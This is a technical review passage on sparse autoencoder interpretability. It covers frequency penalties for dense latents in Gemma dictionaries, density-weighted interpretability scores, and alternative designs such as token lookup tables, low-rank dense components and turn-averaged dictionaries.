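Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, using chat data. They compared dictionaries trained with the new penalty to ordinary JumpReLU, Gated and TopK dictionaries.

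The penalty largely eliminated latents above 10% density, and with p₀ = 0.1 it had no noticeable effect on the rest of the histogram. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary JumpReLU penalty but still compared favourably with Gated and TopK. Most of JumpReLU's advantage over Gated dictionaries evidently didn't depend on very frequent latents, which partly answers a question raised in the original JumpReLU work.

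The unchanged histogram is weak evidence against splitting. Comparable dictionaries for the base model had at most about 79 latents above 10%. If each had split into eight, the pieces would make up about 0.5% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents, which is easy to miss in a histogram.

The arithmetic gives some reason to suspect splitting. Training with the penalty can also raise a dense latent's threshold, so that it fires only when its signal is strong. If an opposite pair represents a Gaussian signal with a variance of 4λ, each latent has a density of 31% under the L0 penalty. If only the thresholds change, this falls to about 15% with p₀ = 0.1 and 5% with p₀ = 0.01. With a variance of 100λ, the density falls only from 46% to 38% or 24%, respectively. Higher thresholds alone would therefore leave the strongest signals with dense latents, so if such signals were present, the dictionary must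 have split them or stopped representing part of them.

It is less obvious how a dictionary would split a signal that varies along a single line. Latents that depend only on this signal would overlap, since each fires on everything above its own threshold. To divide the tokens between them, they must also depend on something else, such as the topic. For example, a position latent might split into one that fires late in legal documents and another that fires late in computer code.

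### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Researchers usually score a dictionary's interpretability by averaging the scores of a random sample of its latents. Smith and colleagues point out that this gives an uninterpretable latent that fires on half of all tokens the same weight as one that fires on one token in a million.

They illustrate the problem with a deliberately bad dictionary. N of its latents completely reconstruct the N-dimensional activation vectors, and each of the others detects a specific pair of adjacent words. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 latents, if the word-pair latents score 1 for interpretability and the rest score 0, the average is 0.99, even though the word-pair latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

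The team's alternative weights each latent's score sᵢ by its density:

frequency-weighted score = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

This is the expected score of a latent drawn at random from those active on a typical token. In the example, about 1,000 uninterpretable latents are active on every token, alongside at most one word-pair latent, so the score falls to about 0.001.

Each latent's score is the rank correlation between its true values on new text and the values a language model predicts from a written explanation of the latent.

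The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK dictionaries scored slightly better than the JumpReLU variants. The weighted scores were more informative, falling as L0 rose for nearly all the dictionaries. With the quadratic-frequency penalty, however, they began to rise again at high L0, which the team could not explain. Dictionaries trained with this penalty tended to have better weighted scores than ordinary JumpReLU ones, while Gated dictionaries seemed best at low L0.

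When the score is weighted by density, splitting an uninterpretable latent into eight equally uninterpretable ones doesn't change the average. This suggests that the gain over ordinary JumpReLU didn't come from such splitting alone.

But the pieces might score better without being better explained. For example, if a latent fires late in legal documents, a model could predict many of its activations from the description "legal text". That description would still miss the position signal, which is the reason the latent exists.

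### The case against penalising

A reader of Smith and colleagues' notes raised a similar objection, that the frequent latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace or for a common multidimensional feature. If so, we would expect them to fire often and to look uninterpretable individually. Splitting them would then move the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores rose.

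Two findings described earlier strengthen this objection. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the subspace recurs across random seeds although the latents do not, and few dense latents came back after Sun and colleagues removed the subspace. Neither finding proves that the subspace contains features, but a density penalty does not distinguish subspaces that contain features from those that don't.

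The reader also argued that the new penalty has no principled basis, whereas ordinary sparsity losses are related to the length of the shortest description of the activations. In the splitting example, recording whether a latent with a density of 40% is active takes at least 0.97 bits per token on average. If eight latents with a density of 5% each divide the same tokens among themselves, recording which of them is active, if any, takes about 2.17 bits. Splitting more than doubles the length of this part of the description, yet it reduces the quadratic-frequency penalty by 70%.

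One of the team replied that many ad hoc training methods have worked well in machine learning, and that using them is fine as long as the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader agreed, but doubted that automated interpretability scores do. The real disagreement seems to be about what these scores measure. If a good score means that a dictionary has found the model's features, the penalty helps a little, but if scores can rise when a dense signal breaks into narrower pieces, they can't show whether the penalty helps.

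Smith and colleagues had themselves raised much the same doubts. They were unsure whether removing frequent latents was the right aim. They thought some might be pathological and others legitimate, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would wrongly penalise the legitimate ones too. They also warned that splitting might be "sweeping the problem under the rug", and that Gated dictionaries might be doing the same. That would fit the earlier counts, in which Gated dictionaries had few latents above 10% but many between 1% and 10%.

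The team had not tested the new dictionaries on practical tasks and never followed up the question. In the same notes, it announced it was giving less priority to basic research on SAEs, partly because they had done worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests.

One method from that project could help here, though. The team trained probes on both the original residual stream and the dictionaries' reconstructions, and found that the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent. The same comparison would work for position or output entropy. If a probe can recover position from an ordinary dictionary's reconstruction but not from a frequency-penalised one, the penalty has removed the signal. If it can recover position from both, the signal remains, spread over more latents.

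### Frequency penalties in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used the penalty anyway in *Gemma Scope 2*, a major public release with JumpReLU dictionaries trained on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that all the dictionaries were trained with an additional frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming.

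The main sparsity penalty in these dictionaries is different from the one in the March notes. It keeps the number of active latents near a chosen target L*:

λ × (2/L*) × (L0 − L*)²

A second penalty targets only the frequent latents. With an aggressive version, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They measured this on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, again leaving out special tokens. They don't compare these dictionaries with otherwise identical ones trained without the frequency penalty, so its effect on reconstruction is unknown.

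They still found that more frequent latents in Gemma 3 1B were slightly less interpretable than rarer ones. So interpretability also declines with frequency among latents below 10%, and a cut-off there doesn't remove the decline.

The release also makes the findings on Gemma 2 harder to check. Anyone who repeats Sun and colleagues' search for dense latents in Gemma Scope 2 will find none, whether or not Gemma 3 has dense signals. It would be better to test for the signals in the residual stream and then look for groups of latents that represent them together.

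Elsewhere, very dense latents remain common. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measured firing frequencies across several kinds of dictionary. The most frequent latent fired on about 99% of inputs or more in the typical ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU dictionary, and on about 60% in the typical TopK dictionary. Usually only 0.02% to 0.04% of latents fired on more than 90% of inputs, but in one JumpReLU dictionary for a Pythia model 10.18% did. At that rate, a dictionary of 10,000 latents would have over 900 active on an average input, which is close to the bad dictionary that Smith and colleagues imagined.

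A fair test of any frequency penalty would use data in which some true features are known to be dense. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a synthetic benchmark whose features have base firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%, so a dictionary without dense latents can't match all of them one to one. Training a frequency-penalised dictionary on it would show whether the penalty splits the most common features, drops them or leaves them mixed with others.

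### One vector per token

The alternative to a penalty is to move some of the reconstruction out of the sparse latents. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, did this for the identity of the current token. They added a lookup table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Df + c + w(token)

The encoder stays the same, so the table affects only the reconstruction. For each token, w starts as half the model's activation when that token appears alone after the start-of-sequence marker, and training then adjusts it.

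They objected that dictionaries use too many latents to memorise common tokens and short phrases, and did not set out to deal with dense latents. They estimated that 35% to 45% of the latents in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Information about the current token is present at every position, but any particular token is fairly rare, so the dictionary represents this information with many sparse latents, much as it represents position in GPT-2's first layer.

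At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the table allowed the same reconstruction with about 25% fewer active latents. Across layers 5 to 11, TopK dictionaries with the table reached the final accuracy of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia 1.4B, replacing the stream at layer 12 with a TopK reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% without the table and 4.5% with it. At layer 20, the table reduced the increase from 15.5% to 12.1%, a smaller relative improvement. Dooms and Wilhelm caution that all the Pythia dictionaries were undertrained.

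Some of the gain may come from the table's size. For GPT-2 small, it contains about 39 million numbers, roughly twice as many as the encoder and decoder combined. But it needs very little computation, because each token uses only one of its vectors.

Dooms and Wilhelm also rated 20 latents from each of several dictionaries without knowing which dictionary each latent came from. The average complexity, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when they added the table to a TopK dictionary. They describe this result as preliminary because they rated so few latents.

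They don't report activation densities, but the design should affect some dense latents more than others. The table can represent anything that depends only on the current token, which leaves the latents to represent the rest. Much of the information about word class is in the token itself. Suppose a word-class signal has a variance of 4λ and token identity explains 80% of it. The remaining variance is 0.8λ, so by the earlier derivation the density of each latent in an opposite pair would fall from 31% to about 13%.

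Position and topic latents should hardly change, because the same word can appear early or late and in texts about many subjects. Comparing the dense latents in dictionaries with and without a table would therefore be an easy way to test which ones only reflect the current token.

### A table for position

The same idea could work for position in the context, using a second table with one vector per position. In the first layer of GPT-2, where x = t + p, the two tables together would reconstruct every vector exactly, leaving nothing for the sparse latents to reconstruct.

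Deeper in a model, a position table could represent only the average vector at each position. If a latent's apparent link to position comes from features that become more common later in a text, the table would capture their average effect but not their variation between texts. Representing position within a sentence or paragraph would require tables that restart at each boundary, and the model apparently uses a subtler criterion for paragraph breaks than the presence of a newline.

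Simpler measures, such as leaving the first token out of the training data or rescaling its long vector, don't deal with signals that change gradually over the context.

### A dense component beside the sparse latents

A more general design doesn't specify in advance what the dense signals are. It adds a small linear component that is active on every token:

x̂ = Df + c + UVᵀx

Vᵀ projects the residual stream down to r numbers, and U maps them back. The 24-dimensional component that Deng, Jin and colleagues trained is an example of the general approach.

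The component has to be small, because if r equalled the number of dimensions in the stream, UVᵀ could copy x perfectly and the latents would learn nothing. A transcoder doesn't have this problem, because its target is the output of an MLP, which a linear map can't copy from the input. McDougall and colleagues could therefore include a full linear path from input to output in some of their transcoders. This path improved reconstruction at a given L0 in both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. On one example prompt, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for a given share of the influence on the model's prediction.

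In an SAE, the linear component can replace opposite pairs. Each of its r numbers can be positive or negative, and none of them adds to the sparsity penalty. But it doesn't necessarily make the description shorter. With a signal variance of 4λ, each pair contributes 0.62 to the L0, so 24 pairs contribute about 15 active latents per token, while the component uses 24 numbers on every token. A comparison that counts only the sparse latents therefore understates how many numbers this design uses.

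Like a pair of dense latents, the component may absorb variation that comes from many sparse features, but this does fairly little damage. In a stream of 2,304 dimensions, like that of Gemma 2 2B, a 24-dimensional subspace contains on average about 1% of the squared length of an unrelated sparse feature, so the sparse latents can still detect that feature from the other 99%. If a frequency penalty wrongly suppresses a real dense signal, however, the dictionary may lose most of it or scatter it over many latents.

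This design does not try to find individual dense features. Any invertible mixing of the r numbers can be reversed in U without changing the output, so the axes within the component have no meaning. This may be a more accurate way to describe the dense latents that change from seed to seed. People are inclined to label a latent that has its own index number, whereas a 24-dimensional block clearly still has to be searched for position, confidence or topic.

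### Averaging over a turn of conversation

Dense signals also differ in how quickly they change. A topic latent may stay active for a hundred tokens, while a word-class latent switches on and off with almost every word. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) use this difference to summarise long conversations, not to deal with dense latents. They average the residual stream over each user or assistant turn and train a dictionary on the averages.

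They argue that much of a token's vector has to represent where the token is in the context and what comes next, and that averaging smooths this away. Turns in their data had about 168 tokens on average. Averaging over 168 tokens leaves 1/168 of the variance of a signal that varies independently from token to token, but doesn't change a signal that stays constant throughout the turn. Averaging should therefore remove most word-class and sentence-position signals but preserve topic and style.

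According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a language model chose the turn-averaged latents over ordinary ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn from a real chatbot conversation. The turn-averaged latents were less useful for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, because ordinary latents often reveal specific words.

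Der and colleagues also tried to represent both parts of the signal, by writing each token's vector as the turn's average plus a remainder:

xₜ = x̄ + (xₜ − x̄)

Their decoupled design trains a separate dictionary on each part. The nested design uses a single dictionary to reconstruct individual tokens, and half of its latents must also be able to reconstruct the average. All the dictionaries had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per token. The errors below are fractions of the vectors' squared length.

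| Design | Error on turn averages | Error on individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested dictionary represents the averages far better than the ordinary one and reconstructs individual tokens almost as well. So at least some slowly changing information can have its own place in a dictionary with little loss in reconstruction accuracy.

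The study doesn't report activation densities, so its connection with dense latents is indirect. One could test the connection by checking whether the topic pairs move into the half of the nested dictionary that reconstructs averages, and whether position and word class stay in the other half. Using a turn's average also complicates explaining the model's computation, because the average includes later tokens that weren't available to the model when it processed an earlier one. Der and colleagues mention a design by Lubana and colleagues that avoids this by separating what past context predicts about a token's vector from what the token adds. A signal that persists from token to token, such as a topic or a steadily rising count, would belong mostly to the predictable part.
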